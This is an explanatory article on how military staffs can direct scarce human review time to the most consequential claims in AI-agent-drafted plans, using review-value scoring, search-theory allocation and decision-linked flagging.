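# Directing limited human review time to the most consequential parts of agent-drafted military plans

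## Agent-drafted plans and the shortage of review time

Consequence-based review is a method for checking military plans drafted by artificial intelligence (AI) agents. These are systems, usually built on language models, that carry out multi-step tasks with little guidance along the way. Agents can write estimates, courses of action and orders faster than a military staff can check them. Reviewers therefore start with the parts where errors would do the most harm, then check a sample of the rest.

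### What a planning staff produces, and who checks it

No commander can take in everything relevant to a decision, so a staff divides the work. Officers for intelligence, operations, supply and other functions each keep a running estimate, which the Center for Army Lessons Learned defines as an ongoing assessment of progress toward an end state. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* treats this estimate as the basic unit of staff work, through which a section turns raw information into a judgement the commander can use.

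In the US Army, the estimates feed the military decision-making process, a seven-step method for turning a higher headquarters' guidance into an order that units can carry out. In the second step, mission analysis, the staff works out what the unit must do, what resources it has, what the enemy may do, and what must be assumed for now. The staff then develops courses of action, or alternative ways of doing the job, and tests and compares them. The commander chooses one, and the staff writes it up as an operation order, which consists of a basic order with annexes on intelligence and other specialised matters. Warning orders go out before the operation order so that subordinate units can start preparing, and fragmentary orders amend it afterwards.

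The volume of planning detail is large even without AI. *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (Harrell, 2026), which covers large-scale combat operations (LSCO), describes a division that manages three fights at once. One cell controls the current fight, a future operations cell prepares the next, and a plans cell works on those after that. The plans cell hands over a matrix showing which brigade needs what support on which objective each day, and the future operations cell refines it into blocks of two or four hours. Nearly every box in the matrix could be wrong. The Army's manning tables give the plans cell nine people and the future operations cell five.

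Much of the checking happens inside the sections, where a chief reads what the section has written. According to the Center for Army Lessons Learned's *First 100 days XO/S-3 Handbook*, a battalion's executive officer and operations officer run the staff while the colonel commands. The commander reviews and signs the basic order but does not have to sign every annex. In *7-41 Signature*, a Marine Corps University training page, the commander signs after two checks. Reconciliation compares the parts of the order with one another, and a crosswalk compares the order with those of other headquarters. The page lists as a common problem that commanders sign before the staff has found the gaps.

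The handover between cells should also serve as a check. Harrell argues that a team that did not write the plan asks questions and sees changes that the original planners miss after days on the same problem. But the Army's exercise observers typically see handovers that consist of files dropped in a folder. Review was therefore already in short supply before agents began drafting plans.

### What agents now draft

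Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie, three captains on a brigade staff of the 101st Airborne Division, described for the Modern War Institute how they divided planning work between AI tools and people. The tools extracted tasks and deadlines from a division's order and prepared material for mission analysis. They also turned a transcript of the plans officer talking through the operation into a first-draft brigade order in thirty minutes. The officers developed the courses of action themselves, and people still set the commander's intent, authorised fires and accepted risk.

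Official counts of agents are large but do not separate planning from other work. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee in May that GenAI.mil, the Department of War's platform for commercial AI models, had deployed over 60,000 agents. Two months later, Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reported more than 100,000 agents and 1.7 million users. Stanley's examples are agents that search the US Code or give guidance on the law of armed conflict, so the totals are poor evidence about agent use by planning staffs. His office and US European Command are also developing an initiative to use agents in that command's decision-making, which is more relevant to planning.

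Agent Network, a project with three combatant commands that the department unveiled on 25 June 2026, is closer still. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds, but do not select or strike targets autonomously. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* adds that the agents are to recommend courses of action. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* reports that the Army Research Laboratory is testing COA-GPT, an experimental generator of courses of action, in a large exercise at Fort Irwin. Launching or testing a tool does not mean it is ready for use. In January, an officer on an Air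 Force experiment told Breaking Defense (2026) that none of the six AI tools in it was ready for operational use by planning staffs.

### Fourteen students against two

An experiment at the US Army Command and General Staff College, a school for mid-career officers, gives some idea of how far drafting can outpace checking. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, 2026) compares two teams on the mission analysis step. Fourteen students worked in the usual way from the base order, its annexes and the commander's guidance, with minimal help from AI. Two students built agents on Palantir Vantage, a commercial data platform, to produce a parallel briefing.

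The pair divided the work among four agents. An "overall" agent received all the scenario documents together with Army doctrine, and wrote running estimates and lists of tasks, assumptions, shortfalls and risks. An intelligence agent worked only from the base order, the intelligence annex and the relevant doctrine, and described the terrain and the enemy. A "combined" agent merged their output into a timeline, a problem statement, a mission statement and criteria for judging courses of action. The last agent compiled the briefing entirely from the other agents' output, without access to the original scenario, so it had no source to check their work against.

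The fourteen students took about five hours according to the article, although its listed times for analysis, slides and rehearsal add up to five and a half. The pair took two hours, one to set up the agents and one to generate the products. Weist and Kepley count this as a gain of three hours. The difference in human attention is much bigger if everyone worked throughout, with about 70 person-hours going into the students' briefing and 4 into the agents'.

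The quality score measured how closely the agents' briefing matched the human briefing, with 100 per cent meaning an exact match. The agents' briefing scored 60 per cent overall and 90 per cent without the slides that depended on graphics. The intelligence section scored only 30 per cent because the agent could describe a map overlay in words but could not draw one. The missing elements included risk assessments, and Weist and Kepley attributed their omission to the agents' instructions. They judged the agents' problem and mission statements clearer and more concise than the students'.

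These percentages are weak evidence. Weist and Kepley describe a single comparison and mention no independent raters. They also measure similarity to the human briefing rather than accuracy, so an agent that repeats a mistake in the briefing scores better than one that corrects it. They call human validation essential but report no time for it. The three hours saved were in producing a draft, and the experiment doesn't show how much of that time a proper check would have used up.

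Even so, the person-hours matter, because when fourteen people write an analysis, they check some of it as they write. Somebody worked out each march time and can explain it, and staff sections discover their disagreements when they combine their parts. Weist and Kepley acknowledge the worry that a coherent machine draft can hide unresolved priorities that a human staff would have argued over. With agents, the officer's job shifts from building the analysis to interrogating it, according to War on the Rocks, and officers may come to trust polished output that they did not build and cannot easily check.

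Weist and Kepley answer that a staff freed from rote work has more time for judgement. That depends on whether the headquarters keeps the people and spends the saved hours on review. Had all fourteen students stayed and spent the three saved hours on review, they would have had 42 person-hours for it, compared with 6 for the pair alone. War on the Rocks favours smaller headquarters that keep their experienced officers, which protects expertise but still leaves fewer people to read the drafts. Weist and Kepley also list more iterations among the benefits of the time saved, but each iteration adds another draft to check.

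### Errors on the page and errors in action

An error in a document is a wrong statement, number or instruction, and it leads to an error in action when a unit or machine wrongly does something, or fails to do something, because of it. The brigade officers writing for the Modern War Institute found many document errors in their AI drafts: wrong unit designations, inverted phase lines (the lines on a map that mark the stages of an operation), plausible but invented names for control measures, and estimates of movement time that were off by 30 to 60 minutes. Their section chiefs caught these errors while they could still be fixed by correcting the text. The officers warn that if a subordinate unit had received and executed any one of them, the result could have been fratricide or a missed linkup.

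Many errors in a written plan never lead to action. A wrong figure in an annex that no unit uses does no harm, and a battalion commander may spot an impossible timing and call to ask about it. Other errors lead to action before anyone has signed the main order. Harrell wants warning orders detailed enough for targeting staff to request support 72 to 96 hours before execution, so a mistake in a warning order can trigger requests and preparations. An agent with permission to transmit orders or requests itself would leave even less time to catch the mistake. A headquarters therefore has two chances to stop an error, once in the written plan and once when the action is about to begin. At either point, the harm to weigh is the harm the action would cause.

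### The terms, and a worked example

The unit of review is the claim, meaning one checkable statement, number or instruction in a plan. A sentence can contain several claims. For example, "Second Battalion crosses by the northern bridge at 0400" specifies a unit, a route and a time, and any of these could be wrong while the others are right. The sentence also assumes that the bridge can carry the battalion's vehicles, but that assumption is a claim only if somebody writes it down. Checking a list of claims one by one does not reveal what is missing from the list, as with the missing risk assessments at the staff college.

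A flag marks a claim or an action for human review, and the remainder is all the claims in the plan without a flag. Each claim also has a consequence weight, which is the estimated loss if the claim is wrong and nobody catches the error. For example, the location of a hospital near a target has a high weight, while the spelling of a headquarters' name in a distribution list has a low one. The weight doesn't depend on the chance of error, so the hospital's location may be the best-verified fact in the plan and still weigh more than a page of doubtful supply figures.

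Suppose agents have drafted a plan of 600 claims, and a reviewer needs six minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take 60 reviewer-hours, but the headquarters has only five officers with three hours each, or 15 reviewer-hours. The staff flags 100 claims, which take 10 hours to check, and spends the other 5 hours on a sample of 50 from the remaining 500. That leaves 450 claims unchecked. These figures are invented for easy arithmetic and leave out the time spent flagging. At six minutes a claim, the two students at the staff college could have checked 60 claims in the three hours they saved.

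We also assume for now that reviewers correct every error in the claims they check and never make a correct claim wrong. Any error in the drafted claims that survives review must then be among the 450 unchecked claims. If the staff had instead picked its 150 claims at random, it would on average have caught a quarter of the errors and averted a quarter of the loss they would cause. Flags are worth having only if they help the staff avert more than a quarter of the loss. The best way to divide the review hours depends on each claim's chance of error and the time needed to check it, as well as its consequence weight.

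Each of the 100 claims has at least one of four kinds of flag, and a claim with several flags counts only once. The first kind marks claims that bear on the commander's decisions, such as the report that would trigger the release of the reserve. The second marks key assumptions, which the plan takes for granted and would fail without. The third marks irreversible or lethal actions, which wait at an approval gate until a named person approves them. This safeguard weakens when the approver has too many actions to decide on. The fourth marks departures from the baseline, the earlier approved plan or order with which the staff compares the new draft. The staff draws its other 50 claims at random from the remainder. On average this sample catches only a tenth of the errors in the remainder, but it lets the staff estimate the elusion rate, which is the share of unflagged claims that are wrong,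 and from that the number of errors left in the 450 unread claims.

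## How to divide review time among claims

The staff in the worked example had 15 reviewer-hours for a plan that needed 60, and used flags to allocate most of them. They can allocate the hours more precisely by estimating how likely each claim is to be wrong, how much harm the error would do, how likely a check is to prevent that harm, and how long the check takes. The formulas that combine these estimates are short, and most of the difficulty is in making the estimates.

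### From chance of error to review value

An agent's plan to cross a river might include three claims: the march time to the bridge, the load the bridge can carry, and the location of a hospital near a target on the far bank. The march time has a 4 in 10 chance of being wrong, but an error would only delay the column, a loss of 10 units. The bridge's capacity has a 1 in 10 chance of being wrong, and an error would cause a loss of 100 units. The hospital's location has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, but an error would cause a loss of 10,000 units. These figures are fictitious.

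Multiplying the chance of error, r, by the consequence weight, h, gives the expected loss if nobody checks a claim. This is 10 for the bridge, 4 for the march time and 1 for the hospital, so the bridge comes first, even though the march time is the most likely to be wrong.

Expected loss takes no account of what a check can achieve. Suppose the reviewer has only an old survey of the bridge and would put a wrong capacity right 3 times in 10. The other two claims are easier, because the reviewer can measure the route and look up the hospital on a list of protected sites, and would correct an error 9 times in 10. The checks also take different amounts of time. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, combine all four quantities, with c for the chance of correction and q for the cost of the check:

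review value = r × c × h / q

| Claim | r | h | r × h | c | r × c × h | q (minutes) | Review value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March time | 0.4 | 10 | 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Hospital's location | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2 | 0.45 |
| Bridge's capacity | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 10 | 0.3 |

The bridge claim has the highest expected loss but the lowest review value, because checking it is slow and usually fails to catch an error. A minute spent checking the march time averts four times as much loss as a minute spent on the bridge.

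According to Park and colleagues, the result can be read as loss averted only under certain conditions. The chances of error must be calibrated, so that about a tenth of the claims rated at 1 in 10 are wrong. The other scales must be proportional, so that a weight of 100 means ten times the harm of a weight of 10. Losses from different claims must also add up, which they don't when one wrong claim feeds into others. Where these conditions fail, the formula can still put claims in a sensible order, but the differences between scores mean little.

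### Fitting checks into the time available

The simplest way to use the scores is to start with the highest and work down until time runs out. This is a greedy method, which takes the best remaining item at each step without revisiting earlier choices. Finding the set of checks that averts the most loss in the time available is a 0-1 knapsack problem, the problem of filling a bag of limited size with the most valuable set of items when each item must go in whole or stay out. Here, an item's size is the time its check takes, and its value is the loss the check averts, r × c × h.

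The greedy method can choose a poor set of claims. With 13 minutes available, a reviewer following the table would check the march time and the hospital, averting 4.5 units of loss in five minutes. The remaining eight minutes are too few to check the bridge. Checking the march time and the bridge instead would take exactly 13 minutes and avert 6.6 units.

The greedy method's shortfall is always smaller than the value of the first check that doesn't fit, so it matters little when there are many short checks. When every check takes the same time, as with the six-minute checks in the worked example, the method gives the exact answer. If the times are in whole minutes, a computer can quickly solve a 600-claim knapsack problem exactly. Errors in the estimates are likely to cause a larger loss than this approximation.

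### When a longer check catches more

The eight wasted minutes came from treating the bridge check as all or nothing. A reviewer can spend anywhere from two minutes to twenty on the survey, and will catch more with more time. The staff therefore has to decide which claims to check and how long to spend on each.

A solution comes from search theory, which a US Navy research group began during the Second World War to help planes and ships find submarines. Bernard Koopman worked out how to distribute limited search effort over the places where a target might be, and presented the theory in the last of three papers (Koopman, 1957). *Resource allocation problems with expensive function evaluations* (2021) traces a family of problems to his work and notes that they are also called nonlinear knapsack problems.

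The theory needs a curve that relates time to detection. Morse (1974), in *Search Theory*, builds one from single glances. If each glance has the same small chance g of catching the target, the chance of missing it n times in a row is (1 − g)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−ng). Counting in minutes instead of glances gives

chance of detection = 1 − exp(−αt)

where t is the time spent and α measures how fast the check works. With α at 0.1 per minute, ten minutes catch 63 per cent of errors and twenty catch 86 per cent, so doubling the time adds much less than the first ten minutes did. According to Morse, people hunting for a book on randomly arranged shelves follow roughly this curve, at 100 to 200 books a minute. A perfectly regular sweep, which never covers the same ground twice, would be certain to find the target in the time that random glances need to reach 63 per cent. A reviewer who goes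 through a claim's sources in order should therefore do better than one who skims.

Now write p for the chance of error and L for the loss, the same quantities as r and h above, and assume that a reviewer who detects an error always corrects it. Spending t minutes on a claim averts an expected loss of pL(1 − exp(−αt)). A little more time averts loss at a rate of pLα exp(−αt) per minute, which falls as t grows. If this rate were higher on one claim than on another, the reviewer could gain by moving time from the slower claim to the faster one. In the best plan, therefore, all claims that receive any time end at the same rate, λ. Solving for t gives Koopman's result:

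t = (1/α) ln(pLα/λ), or zero if that is negative

The value of λ is whatever makes the review times add up to the budget. A claim gets no review time if checking it would avert loss more slowly than λ even at the start. That starting rate, pLα, is the earlier review-value formula with α in place of c/q.

Koopman's weights added up to one because they were the probabilities that a single target lay in each region. Expected losses need not add up to one, but the mathematics doesn't require it. Patriksson and Strömberg (2015), in *Algorithms for the continuous nonlinear resource allocation problem*, survey methods for problems of this type, including a version of the search problem that allows any positive weights. Their best algorithms solved problems with up to 30 million variables in time roughly proportional to the size of the problem, so the calculation for a 600-claim plan is feasible.

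In the earlier example of three claims, pL is 10 for the bridge, 4 for the march time and 1 for the hospital. Suppose the hospital's quick lookup is no longer available, perhaps because two lists disagree, and all three checks now work at the same speed, with α at 0.1 per minute. If the reviewer has 20 minutes, the rule gives 14.6 minutes to the bridge, 5.4 to the march time and none to the hospital.

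| Division of 20 minutes | Bridge | March time | Hospital | Expected loss left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15.00 |
| Even split | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 7.70 |
| All on the bridge | 20 | 0 | 0 | 6.35 |
| Koopman's rule | 14.6 | 5.4 | 0 | 5.65 |

Morse describes the same plan as a series of decisions about where the next bit of effort will do the most good. The reviewer spends the first 9.2 minutes on the bridge, reducing its expected remaining loss from 10 to 4, then divides time equally between the bridge and the march time. The reviewer would add the hospital once the expected loss from each had fallen to 1, after about 37 minutes in total, so the hospital gets no review time in a 20-minute budget.

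This sequence of work has a practical advantage for a staff that doesn't know when the commander will call for the order. Engler (1970) explains in *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory* that, in Koopman's original problem, the plan for a longer search extends the plan for a shorter one. A searcher who gets extra time after an unsuccessful search can therefore continue from there and do as well as if the full time had been known from the start. Review differs from a submarine hunt, which has one target, so failing to find it in one area makes every other area more likely by the same factor. Claims can be wrong independently, and an error found after three minutes frees the rest of that claim's time for the others. The staff should therefore divide the remaining time again as results come in.

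The exponential curve doesn't suit every check. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, considered it fairly realistic for many military searches but found definite drawbacks in other uses, and extended Koopman's theory to other curves. In plan review, the first minutes of a check often catch no errors. If a reviewer needs ten minutes just to get the engineers' report, a rule that allots time in small amounts may never give the check enough time to find anything. It is better to treat such a check as one indivisible item, as in the knapsack problem. Other checks stop finding errors after a certain point, however much time they get. For example, no amount of time with an out-of-date survey will reveal that a flood has since damaged the bridge.

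The rule also depends on accurate weights. Suppose the staff has underestimated the expected loss from the hospital claim, which the rule leaves unchecked. If the true figure is above about 2.3, the claim should have received some of the 20 minutes. If it is above about 5.2, the even split leaves less loss than the rule's allocation.

### Errors that are easy to fix and errors that matter

Park and colleagues tested the review-value formula on a benchmark of 720 answers like those an AI assistant might give to questions about financial tables and scientific claims. Half the answers were correct, and the other half contained five types of errors constructed by the researchers: wrong numbers, reversed directions, unsupported additions, conclusions that didn't match the evidence, and distortions of scope, where an answer claims more than its source supports. The researchers set c and h by hand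 for each type and gave every check the same cost.

One study compared two queues, one ranked by the risk that an answer was wrong and the other by review value. With time to review 20 per cent of the answers, the risk queue left 60.5 per cent of the wrong answers unreviewed, and the review-value queue left 60.0 per cent. There were 360 wrong answers and only 144 reviews, so no queue could have left less than 60.0 per cent, and the review-value queue could not have improved on the risk queue by more than 0.5 percentage points.

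The two queues differed when the researchers counted which errors a reviewer could repair. On average, the risk queue included about 43 repairable errors and the review-value queue about 102. The share of wrong answers still exposed after repair was 0.881 with the risk queue and 0.716 with the review-value queue.

Deterministic rules, rather than people, decided which errors counted as repaired, based on whether the benchmark's own data contained what was needed to correct them. Under these rules, all 60 wrong numbers were repairable, and none of the scope distortions or mismatched conclusions were. The values of c that guided the ranking also followed error type, from 1.00 for wrong numbers down to 0.09 for scope distortions. The ranking therefore favoured repairable errors and was likely to do well on a score that counts repairs. The experiment shows that two queues can catch the same number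 of errors and leave very different ones behind, but it doesn't show how many more errors officers in a headquarters would correct.

The review-value queue caught nearly all the wrong numbers but left every scope distortion unreviewed. In the study's weighting, a scope distortion does twice as much harm as a wrong number, and a mismatched conclusion does three times as much. By this weighting, the share of harm left unreviewed rose from 0.549 with the risk queue to 0.668 with the review-value queue. This is worrying because the method is meant to protect against the most harmful errors. In a military plan, a scope distortion might be a statement that vehicles can use a road, when the source limits this to wheeled vehicles in dry weather. That mistake could strand a tank company, even though the statement contains no wrong number.

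Much of the problem comes from defining c too narrowly, since the benchmark gave credit only when a wrong answer could be corrected. A reviewer who can't establish the bridge's true capacity can still remove the claim from the order, send engineers to inspect the bridge, or tell the commander that the crossing depends on a guess. Any of these may prevent most of the loss. A planning staff should therefore set c as the chance that a check leads to any action that prevents the harm. If that raised the bridge's c from 0.3 to 0.9, its review value would triple to 0.9 per minute, above the hospital's.

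The results also depend on the hand-set values. When Park and colleagues raised the two ratings that make up c by 0.2, the review-value queue lost its advantage, leaving 0.888 of wrong answers exposed against 0.881 for the risk queue. With random changes of up to 0.2, the review-value queue still came out ahead in 94.3 per cent of trials. The gain was about half that of the main test when only 5 per cent of answers were wrong, which may be closer to a competent draft. In that case, exposure after repair fell from 0.632 to 0.551.

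### What the AI's assessment leaves unexplained

An agent can also assess a draft before any person reads it, and that affects what a human look is worth. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, study decisions that depend on several factors, all of which an AI has scored, when people have time to judge only a few. Under a linear model with squared prediction error, they show that the value of asking a person about one factor is the product of two terms:

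value of a human look = predictive relevance × residual uncertainty

Residual uncertainty is the variance in human judgements that the AI's scores can't explain. Predictive relevance measures how strongly this unexplained variance bears on the final outcome.

Checking is most useful where the gap between AI and human judgements is unpredictable, and the size of the gap doesn't matter in itself. For example, the brigade officers' AI drafts contained wrong movement times. If an agent's times were always 40 minutes short, the staff could add 40 minutes to each and would learn little from checking them one by one. If the errors ran in both directions without a pattern, the staff could correct them only by checking each one. A record of the pattern in an agent's errors can therefore save more review time than a record of their frequency.

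Tan and colleagues tested the rule on peer review, using up to 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2019 and 2021. AI models scored each paper on ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and a statistical model then predicted the average score from the paper's reviewers. With scores from GPT-5-mini alone, the predictions were off by about 0.70 points on a ten-point scale. Adding human judgements on three aspects cut the error to 0.475 points, compared with 0.481 for human judgements on all ten. With the two other AI models, the error using human judgements on three aspects was within 0.013 points of that 0.481.

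Simpler rules did much worse. Choosing aspects by predictive relevance alone was significantly worse than choosing at random in 11 of 18 comparisons. Choosing the aspects where the AI and the reviewers seemed most likely to disagree also did badly. However, the successful rule chose the same three aspects for every paper: the rigour of the claims and evidence, originality, and significance. This suggests that, for a planning staff, the method is better for deciding which kinds of judgement always need a person than for ranking hundreds of separate claims.

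The human judgements in this test were proxies. Reviewers weren't asked about the ten aspects; an AI model extracted their judgements from existing reviews, and the scores in those same reviews supplied the outcome to predict. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes the results too favourable. In a stricter test, they took the judgements from one reviewer and the outcome from the others. Three aspects then recovered 89 to 95 per cent of the improvement available from all ten, compared with 94 to 98 per cent before. Both tests measure how well the method predicts past scores, so they don't show that it led anyone to make a better decision.

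The test also revealed a weakness in the rule, which never selected ethics because fewer than 4 per cent of reviews mentioned it and the human judgements hardly varied. A rule that selects factors by variation will miss one that is nearly always fine but occasionally disastrous. Tan and colleagues recommend that a person always judge such factors, regardless of the rule. They also recommend full human reviews of a random fraction of cases. Without these audits, the factors that nobody checks depend entirely on the AI's judgement, and an AI tends to repeat its mistakes from one case to the next. The audits also provide new data for estimating the rule.

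They make no claim about hours saved, since reading a paper takes about as long however many questions the reviewer must answer. Similarly, once an officer checking a plan has opened the engineers' report to verify the bridge, checking the approach road on the next page may take only another minute. The q of a claim therefore depends on what else the officer is checking, so it makes sense to group claims by source before ranking them.

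### Where the estimates come from

Both tests used cases with known answers. Park and colleagues knew which answers were wrong because they had introduced the errors, and Tan and colleagues had thousands of past reviews. A staff with a new plan lacks known answers, but it can estimate r from the errors that reviewers found in earlier drafts, sorted by type of claim, and q and α by timing reviewers at work. The weight h is a judgement about harm for the commander and staff to make.

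To estimate r, the staff would do better to have another model compare each claim with its sources than to use confidence scores, though the scores are easier to obtain. In a pilot with 200 answers, Park and colleagues found that when only 20 per cent of answers could be reviewed, ranking them by self-confidence left 76 per cent of the wrong ones unreviewed. Ranking by a separate AI verifier's judgement left 64 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for random order and 60 per cent for the best possible ranking.

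Scoring takes time too. At ten seconds a claim, an officer would need 100 minutes to score all 600 claims, more than a tenth of the staff's 15 hours. The staff can score types of claim instead, or let an agent do the scoring and look over the results. But an agent that misread a source while drafting may misread it again while scoring and mark the error as safe.

*The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (Hong, 2026) examines optimal search when the searcher's probabilities are wrong. The resulting plan is optimal only according to those probabilities. In one example, the searcher gives the target's true location a probability of two-thirds, and a plan that puts more effort there than the optimal plan does is worse by the searcher's probabilities but more likely to find the target. No method can remove this weakness, because the plan with the best true chance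 puts all its effort where the target is, and a searcher who knew the location wouldn't need to search. Given enough time, the optimal plan will still find the target as long as the searcher hasn't ruled out its true location, but a staff with a quarter of the hours it needs can't count on that.

Staff sections may also disagree in their estimates. Engineers might rate the bridge's capacity as doubtful while intelligence officers rate it as well established. The usual approach is to average the estimates and make one plan for dividing review time. Hong shows that making a plan from each estimate and averaging the plans can give a higher true chance of success. His examples set the target where this method does well, so they don't justify preferring it in general. Making separate plans is still useful because the sections can see which claims to discuss, such as one that gets ten minutes under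 one estimate and none under another.

The estimates are least reliable for small chances of very large losses. The hospital's expected loss of 1 is a 1 in 10,000 chance of error multiplied by a loss of 10,000. If the chance of error is really 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is 10, the same as the bridge's. The best division of the 20 minutes then changes from 14.6 for the bridge, 5.4 for the march time and 0 for the hospital to 9.7, 0.6 and 9.7. In Koopman's formula, with λ held fixed, a tenfold increase in p adds 23 minutes to any claim that already receives time, more than the whole budget.

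Experience will rarely show which estimate of the error rate is right. If 1 location in 1,000 were wrong, a staff that checked 1,000 of them would still have a 37 per cent chance of finding no errors. The loss from an error is just as hard to estimate, because there is no agreed scale for comparing delayed columns with a bombed hospital. An officer who doubles the weight given to a harm doubles the expected loss, so any section that wants its claims checked first has a reason to assume the worst outcome.

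One remedy is to score in broad bands, such as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and to repeat the ranking with the uncertain numbers one band higher and one band lower. Claims that stay near the top each time clearly deserve review. Claims that jump from bottom to top mostly concern rare catastrophes, and giving them a minimum checking time works like the protected factors of Tan and colleagues. Suppose the staff reserves 3 of the 20 minutes for the hospital and divides the other 17 by Koopman's rule. Reserving that time raises the expected loss from 5.65 to 6.15 if the original estimate was right, but lowers it from 14.7 to 12.8 if the chance of error was ten times higher.

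## Flagging claims that bear on the commander's decisions

Scoring 600 claims one by one takes time and a lot of guesswork. Many headquarters already keep a short list of the information that matters most to their commander, and the first kind of flag uses this list to find the claims on which the commander's decisions depend. US forces call the items on the list commander's critical information requirements (CCIRs).

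### What the list contains

A commander's critical information requirement (CCIR) is information the commander has identified as critical to a timely decision. Joint Staff J7's *Commander's Critical Information Requirements (CCIRs) Insights and Best Practices Focus Paper* (2020), written by a training division that observes joint headquarters, describes two types. A priority intelligence requirement (PIR) concerns the enemy or the environment, such as whether an armoured battalion is moving towards a bridge. A friendly force information requirement (FFIR) concerns the commander's own forces and their support, such as whether a tank company has enough fuel.

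In a joint headquarters, the intelligence directorate usually proposes the priority intelligence requirements (PIRs), while the plans directorate and the future operations cell propose the friendly force information requirements (FFIRs). The commander approves both. *Commander's Critical Information Requirements* (Bolton and Prescott, 2024) says that any staff section can suggest a requirement, but that the commander is the most important person in the process.

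Commanders also want to hear immediately about many events that require no decision from them, such as a soldier's death or an unaccredited journalist in the area. Staffs often mistakenly list these as commander's critical information requirements (CCIRs). Flagging claims about such events for the same reason would fill the review queue with claims that affect no decision.

Each CCIR should serve a decision point, where the commander expects to have to choose. Planners record these points on a decision support template, which places them on a timeline and lists the PIRs, FFIRs, possible action, risk and time sensitivity for each. Bolton and Prescott put the same logic into a sentence: *if* the PIRs are confirmed, *and* the FFIRs are met, *then* the commander takes the decision. The commander still judges when to act. Bolton and Prescott advise staffs to work backward from the decision to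 the information it needs.

### Tracing a decision into the draft

Reviewers can follow the same path and continue it into the text of the plan:

1. List the decisions on the template.
2. List the PIRs and FFIRs under each decision.
3. Search the draft and its annexes for the claims that answer each requirement.
4. Flag those claims and their direct supports, meaning other claims that would change the answer if they were wrong.

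The third step needs care because a CCIR, such as whether the enemy will counterattack, is usually still unanswered when the staff writes the plan. The draft can give only the staff's current estimate, the event that would settle the question, and the arrangements for observing and reporting that event. All three should carry a flag, since a mistake in any of them could make the commander decide wrongly or too late. The intelligence staff's collection plan helps locate them. Bolton and Prescott describe it as breaking each PIR into smaller questions and recording who will look for the answers, when the report is due and who receives it.

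The fourth step stops at direct supports because tracing further back would flag too many claims. If each claim rests on three others, tracing one claim back one step adds 3 claims, two steps add 12, and three steps add 39. Tracing sixteen answers back three steps would give 640 claims, including the answers, if none overlapped. That is more than the whole plan contains. Stopping early leaves some deeper errors unflagged, although a reviewer who opens the source of a direct support may find them anyway.

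Tracing can also reveal requirements that have no matching claim in the draft. For example, the template may require a report that the enemy is moving, but the draft assigns no unit to watch the road.

### Committing the reserve

Suppose the 600-claim plan sends a brigade across a river and keeps a tank company on the near bank as a reserve. Under one entry in the template, the commander commits the reserve if the enemy's armoured battalion heads for the bridgehead and the reserve can get there first. Tracing this entry into the draft produces six claims, all invented for this example.

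| Claim in the draft | Where it appears | Why it gets a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The enemy battalion is in the forest east of the river. | Intelligence annex | Current estimate for the PIR |
| 2. Scouts will watch the forest road junction from 0200. | Collection plan | Source of the report that triggers the decision |
| 3. The enemy needs 120 minutes to get from the junction to the bridgehead. | Intelligence annex | Sets the deadline |
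| 4. The reserve has enough fuel and ammunition. | Supply annex | Answers an FFIR |
| 5. The reserve can reach the bridgehead 90 minutes after the order. | Basic order | Answers an FFIR |
| 6. The northern bridge can carry the reserve's tanks. | Engineer annex | Direct support for claim 5 |

Claims 3 and 5 leave the commander 30 minutes to receive the scouts' report and decide. In their Modern War Institute article, the brigade officers reported that movement times in their AI drafts were off by 30 to 60 minutes. If the plan understates the reserve's movement time by 30 minutes, the commander has no time left to receive the report and decide. With a 60-minute error, the reserve arrives half an hour after the enemy even if the commander gives the order at once. Neither claim looks wrong by itself, and they are in different parts of the plan, so one reviewer should check them together.

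There is some reason to estimate a higher chance of error for routes and march times than for, say, unit names. In Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026), Colonel Ryan Bell, whose brigade of the 101st Airborne Division is introducing AI into all its staff sections, said that large language models don't really understand three-dimensional space. This is one commander's judgement, not a measured error rate.

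How long a reviewer should spend on a flagged claim depends partly on whether a plausible error would change the commander's decision. Suppose the draft says the reserve has fuel for 100 kilometres when it has enough for only 80. If the move is 25 kilometres, the commander would decide the same way, and the reviewer can correct the figure and move on. If the march time were wrong by the same proportion, the reserve could arrive too late to save the bridgehead.

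At six minutes each, the six checks take 36 minutes. Eight decisions with six claims each would produce 48 flags and take 4.8 hours, almost half of the ten hours the staff set aside for flagged claims. The real total would probably be lower because decisions share claims. The bridge's capacity, for instance, may also matter to the decision to bring supplies forward. A shared claim needs only one check, but its consequence weight should reflect every decision that relies on it. The plan also assumes that the bridge will still be standing, which falls under the key assumptions flag.

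### Where CCIRs fit review badly

CCIRs direct reconnaissance, analysis and reporting, so they concern what the commander doesn't yet know. A reviewer also has to look for what the staff wrongly believes it knows. If the engineers regard the bridge's capacity as settled, nobody will write a CCIR about it. In the example, the capacity is flagged only because it directly supports the reserve's arrival time. Facts with no such link to a decision stay in the remainder, however harmful an error in them might be.

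The method also suits lower headquarters better than higher ones. A brigade commander can often foresee the decision to commit a reserve. At higher levels, Joint Staff J7 found that commander's critical information requirements (CCIRs) tied to prearranged, time-sensitive decisions were often too narrow. Commanders there make many of their major decisions after a broad assessment of whether the campaign is working, rather than in response to a single report. Many therefore include their main measures of effectiveness among their CCIRs. A theatre headquarters that flagged claims using only the decision points on its template would miss the claims behind those measures.

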